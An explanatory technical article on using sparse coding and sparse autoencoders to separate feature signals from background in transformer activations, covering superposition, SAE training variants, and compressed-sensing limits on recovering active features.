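# Separating signal from background noise in transformer activations with sparse coding, and where it fails

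## What counts as signal and what counts as background

Sparse coding describes data as the sum of a few elements from a large catalogue, called the dictionary. Neuroscientists developed the method in the 1990s to model vision. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the internal parts of neural networks compute, now apply it to transformers, the networks behind current large language models. A transformer's internal state on a given word is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. Researchers hope this list can be broken down into a handful of components that each track something recognisable, such as whether the text is in Arabic or a noun is plural. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network trained on the internal states of the larger one.

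The decomposition always leaves part of each internal state unexplained. Researchers have often called this remainder noise, but whether that label is accurate depends on what they assumed about the signal.

### The residual stream

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel between layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Both read the stream through a linear map and add their output back to it. If x is the stream as it enters a layer, the update is

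x′ = x + Attn(x), then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′),

where Attn also draws on the streams of other tokens. At any depth the vector therefore equals the token's initial embedding plus everything that earlier layers have written. An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one token. It has d dimensions, from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a signal from an early layer stays there until a later layer writes its negative, and signals with different purposes accumulate in the same d numbers. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Elhage et al., 2021) estimates that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the preceding layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1. The model would behave exactly the same if the whole space were rotated and every matrix that reads from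 it or writes to it were rotated to match. Individual coordinates therefore don't show what the stream contains, so signals have to be looked for as directions.

### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space. In word embeddings, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found a direction that was active only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token.

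*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines a representation as linear if features active at strengths w₁, w₂ and so on produce the vector w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …, where each yᵢ is a fixed direction. Only the mapping from strengths to the vector has to be linear. Under this assumption, a model may use any amount of nonlinear computation to detect that a sentence is sarcastic, but it adds the result to the residual stream as a multiple of one vector.

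A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the storage of more features than that, along directions that are not quite perpendicular. The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane, with unit vectors y₁, y₂ and y₃ at 120 degrees to one another, so that the dot product of any two is −½. To read a feature, take the dot product of its direction with the activation, then replace negative results with zero. (Networks do this routinely, through an operation with the name ReLU.)

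| Active features, each at strength 1 | Activation x | Readings on y₁, y₂, y₃ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y₁ | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | y₁ + y₂ = −y₃ | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The features distort one another's readings, which is called interference. When one feature is active, interference does no harm because the ReLU removes it. When two are active, each reads at half its strength, and when three are active, the vectors cancel and the information is lost. The arrangement is worthwhile only if the features are sparse, meaning they are rarely active at the same time.

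"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) showed that small networks can learn such arrangements in training. The networks were trained to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. A purely linear network kept as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rest, whatever the sparsity. A network with a ReLU at the output did the same when features were dense. As S rose, it represented more features than it had dimensions, often in regular figures such as opposed pairs, where each feature takes up half a dimension, or triangles, where each takes up two-thirds. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

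High-dimensional spaces have far more room for features than the plane in the three-feature example. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a layer can hold in a form that linear probes can read may be exponential in its number of neurons. Lack of room is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle, although reading many features at once requires further conditions on their directions and on how many are active.

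### Signal plus background

In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues wrote their model with no remainder: every activation was exactly a sparse combination of feature directions. Later papers add a term. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, adds a vector ε and calls it noise. A more careful version comes from Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*:

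x = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ + Dense(x)

Here yᵢ is a direction in the d-dimensional space, the same for every token. The weight wᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current token. The list of weights w is sparse, meaning that only a few of its n entries are nonzero on any given token, though n may far exceed d. Dense(x) is the part of the activation that can't be described this way. Engels and colleagues allow it to be Gaussian noise, nonlinear features, or anything else that does not fit into a low-dimensional linear subspace.

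Under that last condition, a direction that carries a large weight on nearly every token fits in neither Dense(x) nor the sparse sum. The condition keeps it out of Dense(x) because it is one-dimensional, and it does not belong in the sparse sum because it is not rarely active. It makes more sense to count such directions as background. Background then means everything in an activation that is not a sum of a few rarely active directions, and we can use Dense(x) as its symbol.

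The equation alone does not determine how x splits into signal and background. If every weight is zero, all of x is background. If every activation in the data set has its own direction, one active direction reconstructs each activation perfectly, and there is no background. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, credits Leo Gao of OpenAI with the observation that this second case is uninteresting. The equation is a substantive claim about a model only when the dictionary is much smaller than the data set and few directions are active per token. Changing the dictionary size or the number of active directions changes the amount of background.

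### Three meanings of "noise"

Interference is one of the things that goes by the name of noise, including in the 2022 toy-model paper. For directions of unit length, the reading on direction yᵢ is

yᵢ·x = wᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(yᵢ·yⱼ) + yᵢ·Dense(x),

and the middle term is the interference. It is an error in the reading. The activation contains no extra ingredient that corresponds to it, and someone who knew all the directions and all the weights could compute it exactly and subtract it.

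Dense activity in a few directions is different because it is part of the activation. The simplest case is a large offset that barely changes from token to token. Another would be a quantity that every token has, such as its position in the text, if the model stored it along one or two directions.

"Background noise" can also mean an unstructured remainder that is spread evenly over all d directions and unrelated to the text. Textbook Gaussian noise is like this, and rounding errors in the model's arithmetic would come close.

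Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, picks out dense activity fairly well. This activity appears as a few components with very large variance, and a histogram of the data along one of them is broad, with no concentration of values at the resting level. (A constant offset has no variance, but it shows up in the mean.) PCA is useless, however, for separating sparse features from an unstructured remainder. In the triangle example, let each of the three features be active independently with probability p, at strength 1. The covariance matrix of x is then (3/2)p(1 − p) times the identity, so the variance is the same in every direction, as it is for isotropic Gaussian noise, even though the data contain only sparse features. The two distributions differ in shape. For small p, most activations sit at the origin and nearly all the others at the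 three corners of the triangle, whereas Gaussian noise fills a disc.

Interference can be distinguished from an unstructured remainder because it depends on other features. It vanishes from a reading on tokens where no overlapping feature is active, and deleting one of those features from x changes it.

Engels and colleagues propose a test that does respond to sparsity. Suppose x = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ, where the yᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors and each weight wᵢ is either 0 or a fixed value sᵢ. Then wᵢ² = sᵢwᵢ, so the squared length of x is exactly a linear function of x, namely a·x with a = Σᵢ sᵢyᵢ. For Gaussian noise with mean zero, no linear function helps predict the squared length, because x and −x are equally likely and equally long. On activations from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models, Engels and colleagues could predict the squared length almost perfectly with a linear function, which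 they considered reassuring for the sparse picture. But a dense offset could produce much of the same result, which weakens this evidence. If x is a large constant vector plus a small random fluctuation, its squared length is nearly linear in x even without sparse features, because the cross-term between the two parts accounts for most of the variation in squared length.

### The strong and the weak hypothesis

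How much of x the sparse sum should cover depends on which version of the linear representation hypothesis one accepts. Lewis Smith defines the weak version as the claim that "some or many" of the features a network uses have their own directions, and the strong version as the claim that "all (or the vast majority of)" them do. If the strong version is right, Dense(x) contains little or nothing that the model uses, and a good enough dictionary would cover nearly everything of interest. Dense(x) could contain any amount of what the model uses if only the weak version holds.

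*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) states the strong version of the hypothesis for all features, while *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states it for "all or the vast majority". One counterexample is the days of the week, which transformers represent around a circle, so placing a day takes two numbers. In small recurrent networks on synthetic tasks, Csordás and colleagues also found "onion-like" features that no linear subspace contains. A single case of this kind refutes the claim about all features, but no list of exceptions can refute the looser claim without an agreed way to count features. Sparse coding can handle the circle more easily because it lies in a plane, which a dictionary can cover with several directions. An onion-like feature has no such approximation and would end up in Dense(x).

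Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been the better title. One of his reasons is that the strong version seems to predict a definite set of true features on which large enough SAEs should converge, and he knew of no evidence of this even in toy models. A reader objected that existing methods cannot distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features make no sense to people. Smith replied that a structure would count against the strong hypothesis if it had a clear function in the model but could not be described in terms of single directions, and he gave the multi-dimensional features as an example. That seems right, though the argument then depends on how many such structures there are.

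The objection does show that "signal" in the equation need not be understandable. Smith's example is a variable that counts the rounds of some internal loop. It could be sparse and have its own direction, yet look meaningless to anyone who tries to match it to the text. He also suggests, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a network may have some knowledge only tacitly, as a chess program can move knights correctly without any vector that represents the rule. Such knowledge would be in the weights and the layers' computations, so no decomposition of x would reveal it in either the sparse part or the background.

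Smith says SAEs can be useful even if only the weak version holds. But the weak version does not justify discarding the remainder. In the discussion under his essay, he says the idea that whatever linear directions failed to explain would function like noise came from the toy-model paper, and he agrees that the field should have been more suspicious of that idea.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE estimates the directions and the weights together, from a large sample of activations. An encoder turns x into m numbers, the latents, and a decoder turns the latents back into a vector:

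z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, b and c are bias vectors, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Column i of D is the SAE's candidate for a feature direction, and zᵢ is its estimate of the weight on the current token. The number of latents m is usually much larger than d. Engels and colleagues, for instance, used SAEs with 16,000 latents and more on activations with fewer than 5,000 dimensions. Training adjusts all the parameters to minimise

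‖x − x̂‖² + S(z),

the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity in the latents. There are three common ways to keep z sparse.

| Variant | What σ does | Penalty S(z) | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | sets negative values to zero | α times the sum of all \|zᵢ\| | varies, fewer as α rises |
| TopK | keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero | none | k |
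| JumpReLU | keeps a value above its learned threshold θᵢ, otherwise zero | λ times the number of nonzero zᵢ | varies, fewer as λ rises |

The L1 penalty, which Cunningham and colleagues used, is the oldest of these in work on language models. It penalises the size of a latent as well as its being active, which makes active latents too small. For a single latent with a unit direction and a true weight a, minimising (a − z)² + αz gives z = a − α/2, so every active latent is too small by α/2 and weights below α/2 become zero. The SAE could also lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate, so Cunningham and colleagues fixed the length of the directions.

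TopK and JumpReLU mostly remove the shrinkage because they do not penalize the size of feature activations. Engels and colleagues still measured reconstructions about 10 percent shorter than the originals in Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs. TopK uses the same number of features for every token, even though a comma may need fewer than a word in a complex context. JumpReLU lets the number vary, but the count of active features has zero gradient almost everywhere, so training has to approximate the gradient.

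Two numbers summarise how an SAE performs. L0 is the average number of nonzero latents per token; an SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 60 uses about 0.4 percent of its dictionary at a time. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²,

where E is the average over tokens and x̄ is the mean activation. Zero means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the SAE does no better than the mean. A larger L0 generally buys a lower FVU, so either number means little without the other. FVU also weights everything by variance. An SAE can lose a quiet feature completely and hardly pay for it, while a few loud directions can make up most of the score.

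### Noise by default

The SAE loss has no term for Dense(x). The bias b can absorb a constant offset, but everything else must either pass through the sparse latents or stay in the reconstruction error. Squared error corresponds to a noise model in which the reconstruction error is Gaussian with equal variance in all directions. That assumption is not tested during training, and no SAE parameter estimates the error's size or shape.

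Whether a component goes into the error then depends on its size and the sparsity rule. With the JumpReLU penalty, and for a direction perpendicular to the others in use, switching on a latent to capture a component of size a reduces the squared error by a² and adds λ to the penalty. This lowers the total loss only when a² exceeds λ. A genuine feature that is always weak therefore goes into the error every time, while a strong direction that is active on almost every token can get a latent even though it isn't sparse. TopK keeps the k largest activations, so its cutoff varies, and it drops the component ranked just below the top k however much the model depends on it.

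Engels and colleagues split the resulting error into three parts: Dense(x), the features that the SAE has not learned, and the SAE's inaccuracies in the directions and weights of the features it has learned. They assume that an SAE with m latents learns roughly the m most common features, so the unlearned ones are rarer. These unlearned features are signal by the equation's definition, and a larger SAE can recover some of them. A larger SAE does not reduce Dense(x) and may do little to reduce the inaccuracies, which is one possible reason the error stops falling as SAEs grow. FVU measures only the total error, so a researcher who finds a tenth of the variance missing cannot tell from FVU whether it is background, unlearned features or the SAE's inaccuracies.

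## Reading sparse signals when the feature directions are known

An SAE learns the feature directions and reads the features' strengths at the same time, but the reading is easier to analyse by itself. The best accuracy possible with known directions is also an upper limit for the whole method, since having to learn the directions can only make the problem harder. The theory comes from compressed sensing, the branch of signal processing that recovers a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a shorter list of measurements. Here the long list holds the strengths of m features, and the measurements are the d numbers in the activation x. We assume that the true dictionary, which consists of m directions of length 1, is known.

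### The score of one direction

The simplest score for feature i is the dot product sᵢ = yᵢ·x. As before, this equals the feature's own strength wᵢ plus a false part, which consists of interference from other features and the projection of the background onto yᵢ. The size of the false part depends on how the feature directions are arranged. The standard assumption is that each direction is drawn independently and uniformly from the unit sphere.

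Take two such directions and rotate the space until yⱼ lies along the first axis. The dot product yᵢ·yⱼ is then the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The dot product therefore has mean zero and variance 1/d, and an active feature of strength wⱼ adds wⱼ²/d to the variance of the false part. An isotropic background (one that favours no direction) of squared length B adds B/d by the same argument. With k features active at strength 1, the score of an inactive feature has mean zero and variance

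(k + B)/d,

while the score of an active feature has mean 1 and variance (k − 1 + B)/d.

Interference and background enter this formula in the same way. The squared length of x is close to k + B, so a typical false score is about ‖x‖/√d, which can be computed without knowing k or B. Vompa (2026) points out in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that rescaling x multiplies true and false scores by the same factor, so the normalisation that transformers apply to their activations leaves the problem as hard as before.

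A dictionary has thousands of inactive features, and the one with the largest false score does the damage. Each false score is a sum of many small terms and so is roughly Gaussian. The chance that it exceeds t standard deviations falls off about as exp(−t²/2), so the expected number of such cases among m features is about m·exp(−t²/2), which drops to one at t = √(2 ln m). The largest false score is therefore about

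√(2 ln m) · √((k + B)/d).

A realistic example is d = 2,304, the width of the residual stream in Google's Gemma 2 2B, and m = 16,384, the size of the smallest dictionary that Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) train on it in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*. Then √(2 ln m) is 4.41. By the same reasoning, the weakest of the k true scores is 1 minus √(2 ln k) standard deviations.

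| Active features k | Background B | Standard deviation of false scores | Largest false score | Weakest true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.23 | 1.0 | 0.44 |

With 20 active features and no background, true and false scores are well apart. At 60 they begin to overlap. With 20 features and a background of squared length 100, an absent feature somewhere in the dictionary scores as high as a typical present one. (The formula for the maximum runs about a tenth high at this size, since the largest of 16,384 Gaussian draws is usually nearer 4.0 standard deviations. With that correction the case of 60 features is borderline, and the case with background still fails.)

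Setting the largest false score to 1 gives k + B = d/(2 ln m), or about 119, so active features and background count toward the same limit. Keeping every true score above every false one is stricter. By the same formulas, it allows about 45 active features with no background, or a background of about 29 with 20 active features. The dictionary's size has little effect, since doubling m to 32,768 raises the factor √(2 ln m) only from 4.41 to 4.56.

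A background of 100 makes up five-sixths of the activation's squared length in the table's last row. It does this much harm only if it is spread over all directions and varies from token to token. A constant offset adds the same amount to a feature's score on every token, so subtracting the mean activation removes it. Activity in a few known directions is also easy to remove by projecting those directions out. Projecting out r directions removes, on average, a fraction r/d of a random feature's squared length, which is under half a percent for ten directions in the example.

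### Thresholding

The obvious rule is to declare feature i present when sᵢ exceeds a threshold τ. In the example, the expected number of mistakes can be calculated from Gaussian tails. At τ = 0.6, with 20 active features and no background, there are practically none. With 60 active features, the rule reports between one and two absent features per token and misses a present one about every third token. With 20 active features and B = 100, it reports about 70 absent features along with 19 of the present ones. Raising τ to 0.8 reduces the false reports to about four but increases the misses to about four. That may be tolerable for some purposes, but no threshold recovers the exact set of active features.

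Vompa turns this sort of estimate into a guarantee. For random directions and a set of k active features with strengths of at most 1, the probability that interference anywhere in the dictionary reaches ε is at most

2m · exp(−dε²/(2k)).

With k = 20 and ε = ½ in the example, this comes to just under 2 percent. The number of dimensions needed for a given failure rate grows in proportion to k but only logarithmically with m. When there is also noise, Vompa's proof allots a fixed share of the tolerance ε to noise and the rest to interference, but this split is only for convenience. In practice the two variances add, as in the (k + B)/d formula, so the larger source uses more of the tolerance.

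Vompa also simulated the noiseless case, with 40,000 trials at every combination of up to 24 active features, up to 4,096 directions and up to 512 dimensions. Where thresholding mostly succeeded, a Gaussian approximation predicted the failure rate closely. This supports the arithmetic above, but only when directions are random and features become active independently of their directions. Features in language models may break both assumptions. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions. Their interference helps when both are present, because each raises the other's score, but it wrongly raises the score for "December" when a text mentions Christmas in July.

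Unequal strengths are a separate problem for thresholding. Suppose one feature has strength 10 and 19 others have strength 1. The squared strengths add up to 119, so the largest false score is about 1.0, and the 19 weaker features are as hard to detect as they would be under a background of 100. Unlike that background, the strong feature lies along a single known direction, so anyone who has noticed it can calculate what it adds to every other score.

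### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit makes this correction repeatedly. Mendoza-Smith writes out one version, orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), which works as follows.

1. Set the residual r equal to x, and start with an empty set of features.
2. Find the direction with the largest |yⱼ·r| and add it to the set.
3. Fit the strengths of all features in the set to x together, by least squares.
4. Set r to x minus this fit, and go back to step 2 until the set has k members.

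Plain matching pursuit skips the joint fit and subtracts only the newest feature's contribution, (yⱼ·r)yⱼ. In the example with one loud feature, the first round finds and subtracts that feature, which lowers the largest false score from 1.0 to 0.40 and makes the other nineteen features easy to read. Each later round removes more interference, until only the background interferes with reading the last feature.

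When the strengths are equal, the pursuit still improves on thresholding, but by less. Thresholding needs every true score to be higher than every false one, whereas the pursuit needs only the highest score in each round to be a true one. With unit strengths and no background, the pursuit works comfortably until roughly the point where the largest false score reaches 1. In the example, that is about 119 active features, compared with 45 for thresholding. Vompa found the same dependence on strengths in trained models. Subtracting one feature at a time suited language-model activations, whose strengths fall off steeply, but had a smaller advantage on vision encoders, where strengths are more even.

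OMP never removes a feature it has selected, so if it selects an absent one, the joint fit can only shrink that feature's strength. Iterative hard thresholding avoids this by revising all m strengths in every round, using the features' scores against the residual, and keeping the k largest strengths.

### L1 minimisation and shrinkage

The third classical method looks for all the strengths at once. It chooses the list w that minimises

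½‖x − Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|.

The second term is the L1 norm of w, the sum of absolute strengths. Counting the nonzero strengths would be a more direct measure of sparsity, but minimising with such a count is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. For 20 active features in the example there are about 10⁶⁶ candidate sets. The L1 version has no false local minima, and simple algorithms solve it. The best known, iterative soft thresholding, repeats one update:

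w ← soft(w + ηYᵀ(x − Yw), ηλ),

where Y is the matrix whose columns are the directions, η is a small step size, and soft moves each entry towards zero by ηλ and stops at zero. The term Yᵀ(x − Yw) is a list of scores against the current residual. Starting from w = 0, the first step is an ordinary threshold on the scores yᵢ·x. Later steps score what the current estimate has not explained.

The three features at 120 degrees in a plane show how minimizing the L1 norm can improve on direct readings. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the direct reading of each is ½. If strengths cannot be negative, as in an SAE, every code that reproduces the activation has the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t) with t ≥ 0. Its L1 norm is 2 + 3t, which is smallest at t = 0, so minimizing the norm recovers (1, 1, 0) exactly. If negative strengths are allowed, the minimum is instead at (0, 0, −1), which has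 norm 1.

The L1 term shrinks the estimated feature strengths, as it does in SAEs. A feature that overlaps no other active feature comes out too small by λ. If two active features have cosine c and both have positive strengths, each comes out too small by λ/(1 + c). The shrinkage is therefore larger for features that point away from each other than for similar ones. Each feature loses 2λ when the two are at 120 degrees and two-thirds of λ when they are at 60 degrees.

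When there is a background, λ has to exceed the largest score that the background produces by itself, or absent features will appear in the code. Without a background, λ can be tiny and the shrinkage negligible. In the example, the background's largest score is √(2 ln m)·√(B/d), which is 0.46 for B = 25 and 0.92 for B = 100. Setting λ to these values shrinks a feature of strength 1 to 0.54 and 0.08 respectively. Iteration removes the interference between features, but it cannot subtract the background, because the background is not a combination of other features. For B = 100, even perfect removal of the interference from twenty features lowers the largest false score only from 1.0 to 0.92.

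One way to correct the shrinkage is to use L1 only to choose the features, then fit their strengths by least squares without the penalty. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) lists gated SAEs among the remedies. Gated SAEs divide the encoder in a similar way, with one part selecting which latents are active and another estimating how strongly. Refitting corrects the strengths of the chosen features, but it can't recover a feature that the penalty has already set to zero.

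### Why a one-pass encoder is weaker

An SAE's encoder computes all the latents for an activation in a single pass, so it does no subtraction. This is called amortised inference. The encoder learns during training to approximate sparse codes, which lets it encode each new activation quickly. The amortisation gap is the difference in quality between the encoder's approximation and the best sparse code for the activation. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough, and well enough trained, to return an optimal code for every activation.

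O'Neill and colleagues proved that an encoder of the usual kind is not expressive enough. Suppose a ReLU encoder did recover every code with up to two active features exactly. Present each of the m features alone, at strength 1, and collect the encoder's outputs before the ReLU in an m × m matrix P. The diagonal entries must be 1. The others may be zero or negative, because the ReLU will remove them. Now activate features 1 and 2 together. Before the ReLU the encoder is linear, so its output for feature 1 is 1 + P₂₁. This must still equal 1, so P₂₁ = 0. The same holds for every pair, which makes P the identity matrix, with rank m. But every activation has only d dimensions, so P has rank at most d, which is less than m. That is a contradiction. (A bias does not help, since exact answers at several different strengths force it to zero.)

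In the triangle, the off-diagonal entries of P are −½, which is why two active features each read ½ there.

The theorem rules out exact recovery of every sparse code in one pass, but the errors can still be small. In the worked example with 20 active features, thresholding finds the right set almost every time and gets each strength wrong by about 0.09. O'Neill and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare their result with earlier proofs that shallow autoencoders recover most codes drawn from a random distribution.

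Vafaii and colleagues proved a related result for noisy activations, where the best possible answer is a probability that the feature is present. Their example is wet grass, which could be caused by rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, which statisticians call explaining away. For two features with a positive overlap c and noise of variance 1, the correct log-odds for one feature equal its score plus a constant, minus a correction. The correction is close to zero when the other feature is clearly absent and close to c when it is clearly present. An encoder that computes each latent from one fixed projection of x cannot vary the correction this way. The proof covers ReLU, JumpReLU and several other SAE types. It does not cover TopK, because whether a TopK latent stays on depends on all the others. But TopK does not change the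 values it keeps, so they still include the interference.

O'Neill and colleagues also measured the gap with the true dictionary fixed, on synthetic data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features per sample. They scored each method by the average correlation between true and recovered strengths. An encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10 percent higher than the standard SAE encoder, and optimising the code separately for each sample scored highest. The gap in a problem this small is weak evidence of its size in a language model. In a larger synthetic test, with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active, they trained the encoders on the true strengths, and the one-pass encoder fell slightly further behind.

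A fixed encoder can also do worse on combinations of features it wasn't trained on. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained encoders on some combinations and tested them on others, for instance on features 1 and 3 together when training had paired each of them only with feature 2. The encoders had adapted to their training combinations and did worse on the new ones. When the researchers instead solved the L1 problem separately for each activation using the true dictionary, they recovered the feature strengths almost perfectly at every size they tried. Doing the same with the SAE's learned dictionary did not close the gap, so they concluded that the learned directions were the larger problem.

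### Guarantees for every set of active features

The estimates so far leave open the possibility that recovery fails for some combinations of features. The classical theorems rule this out by giving conditions on the dictionary under which every set of k active features can be recovered. These theorems start with the case of no background noise.

The weakest requirement is that the code be unique. Suppose two different codes, each with at most k nonzero strengths, produced the same activation. Their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and would produce the zero vector. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, so if the spark exceeds 2k, two such codes cannot exist. In the triangle the spark is 3, which guarantees uniqueness for a single active feature. Any 2,304 of the example's random directions are linearly independent,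 so the spark there is 2,305, and every code with up to 1,152 active features is unique. An exhaustive search could therefore find the code if there were no noise, but this result does not provide a practical method.

A condition on mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions, guarantees more. Let k features be active at strength 1. An inactive feature scores at most kμ, and an active one at least 1 − (k − 1)μ. The active ones are certain to win if kμ < 1 − (k − 1)μ, that is, if

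k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

When the strengths are unequal, applying the same argument to the strongest feature shows that OMP's first choice is correct. The residual is then a combination of the same k directions, so every later choice is correct too. Without noise, L1 minimisation succeeds under the same condition. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives the looser condition μ(k − 1) < 1, but this ensures only that any k directions are linearly independent, and uniqueness requires any 2k to be. In the triangle, μ = ½, so k = 2 meets the looser condition, but the representation is not unique because y₁ + y₂ = −y₃.

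For random directions, μ is about √(4 ln m / d), by the same reasoning as for the largest false score, applied to all 134 million pairs. In the example, μ is about 0.13, so the condition becomes k < 4.4 and certifies four active features. Better-placed directions would not help much, because no arrangement of 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions has a coherence below 0.019, and even that value would certify only 26. Learned dictionaries can be far worse. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites evidence that trained SAEs often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions. One such pair brings μ close to 1, and the condition then certifies only one active feature, even though two opposite directions are easy to tell apart when strengths cannot be negative.

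The restricted isometry property (RIP) looks at whole groups of directions instead of pairs. A dictionary has it at order s, with constant δₛ, if

(1 − δₛ)‖w‖² ≤ ‖Yw‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖w‖²

for every w with at most s nonzero entries. Small groups of directions then behave almost as if they were perpendicular. If δ₂ₖ < 1, codes with k active features are unique. If δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, about 0.41, L1 minimisation recovers them all, and it tolerates noise.

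Random directions satisfy RIP with high probability once d exceeds a constant times k·log(m/k), so k can grow nearly in proportion to d, whereas coherence limits k to the order of √d. This advantage does not yet appear at the size of the example, where the simplest estimate of δ₂ₖ, (2k − 1)μ, stays below 0.41 only up to k = 2.

Nobody can check RIP for a given large dictionary, because there are too many groups of directions to test. Nelson and colleagues therefore test it only on groups that occur, each formed by combining the active directions of two codes the SAE has produced. They prove that this weaker property, together with a good reconstruction and enough variety in the data, makes codes nearly unique on that data. Some such condition is necessary, because they also prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs equally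 well with different active features, so knowing the directions is not enough to determine which features are present.

### Why typical sets are easier

The coherence bound guarantees that thresholding works for only four active features, compared with an estimated 45, because the bound assumes the worst case. It assumes that every active feature overlaps the inactive one by the maximum, 0.13, and that all the overlaps have the same sign. For 20 active features, this allows a false score of 2.6. A typical overlap is only 0.02, and the signs are mixed, so the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of active features, and the largest false score in the whole dictionary is 0.41.

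Some sets of active features do cause false readings. In the example, if the 20 features whose directions are most similar to an absent feature's are all active at strength 1, the absent feature's score will be about 1.4. A method that must never fail has to read even this set correctly, and a linear readout needs many more dimensions to do so. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove that reading every set of k features to a fixed accuracy takes a number of dimensions that grows almost as k². They allow the probe for a feature to differ from the feature's own direction, as an SAE's encoder may differ from its decoder. The probes and directions together form a matrix of rank at most d with values near 1 on the diagonal, and such a matrix must have many sizeable entries off the diagonal. Some probe therefore responds with the same sign to many features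 other than its own, and activating k of those together makes its reading inaccurate. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function hardly helps.

For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that L1 and similar methods need about 920 dimensions and linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical transformer has 4,096. These estimates come from formulas with unknown constants, which they set to 1. For random directions and typical sets of active features, more exact estimates are about 1,300 for L1 minimisation and 6,900 for thresholding. This gap is smaller, but 4,096 still falls within it.

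The estimate for L1 comes from Donoho and Tanner, who located the exact boundary between success and failure. As d, m and k grow with the ratios d/m and k/d fixed, the probability that noiseless L1 minimisation recovers a typical code approaches 1 if k/d is below a critical value and 0 if it is above. In the proof, all lists w with L1 norm at most 1 form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, which the dictionary projects from m dimensions down to d. A code with k active features lies on one of the faces, and L1 minimisation recovers it exactly when that face is still on the outside after the projection. In the triangle example, the solid is an octahedron and its projection is a hexagon. The edge from y₁ to y₂ lands inside the hexagon, which is why L1 with signed strengths returned −y₃.

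In the example d/m is 0.14, and the critical k/d is about 0.21.

| Method and requirement, no background | Largest k in the example |
|---|---|
| OMP or L1, every set, certified by coherence | 4 |
| Thresholding, typical sets, equal strengths | about 45 |
| L1 minimisation, typical sets | about 490 |
| Exhaustive search, every set | 1,152 |

If strengths cannot be negative, the L1 limit rises to about 640. The boundary applies to random directions, and dictionaries learned from a language model are not random, so recovery in a model may fail well below the boundary or succeed above it on the combinations that occur in text. Mendoza-Smith proves a recovery guarantee for OMP based on the sum of the largest overlaps, but warns that it may not cover his experiments because he chose k for reconstruction.

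### How background limits the error

With a background, exact recovery is out of reach, and the theorems bound the error instead. If δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1 and the background's length is at most ε, L1 minimisation with that tolerance returns strengths ŵ such that

‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ C₀ · t/√k + C₁ · ε,

where t is the total strength of all features beyond the k largest. The error grows in proportion to the background, and many weak features beyond the top k do limited harm, so recovery degrades gradually instead of collapsing. For δ₂ₖ = 0.2, C₀ is about 4.2 and C₁ about 8.5.

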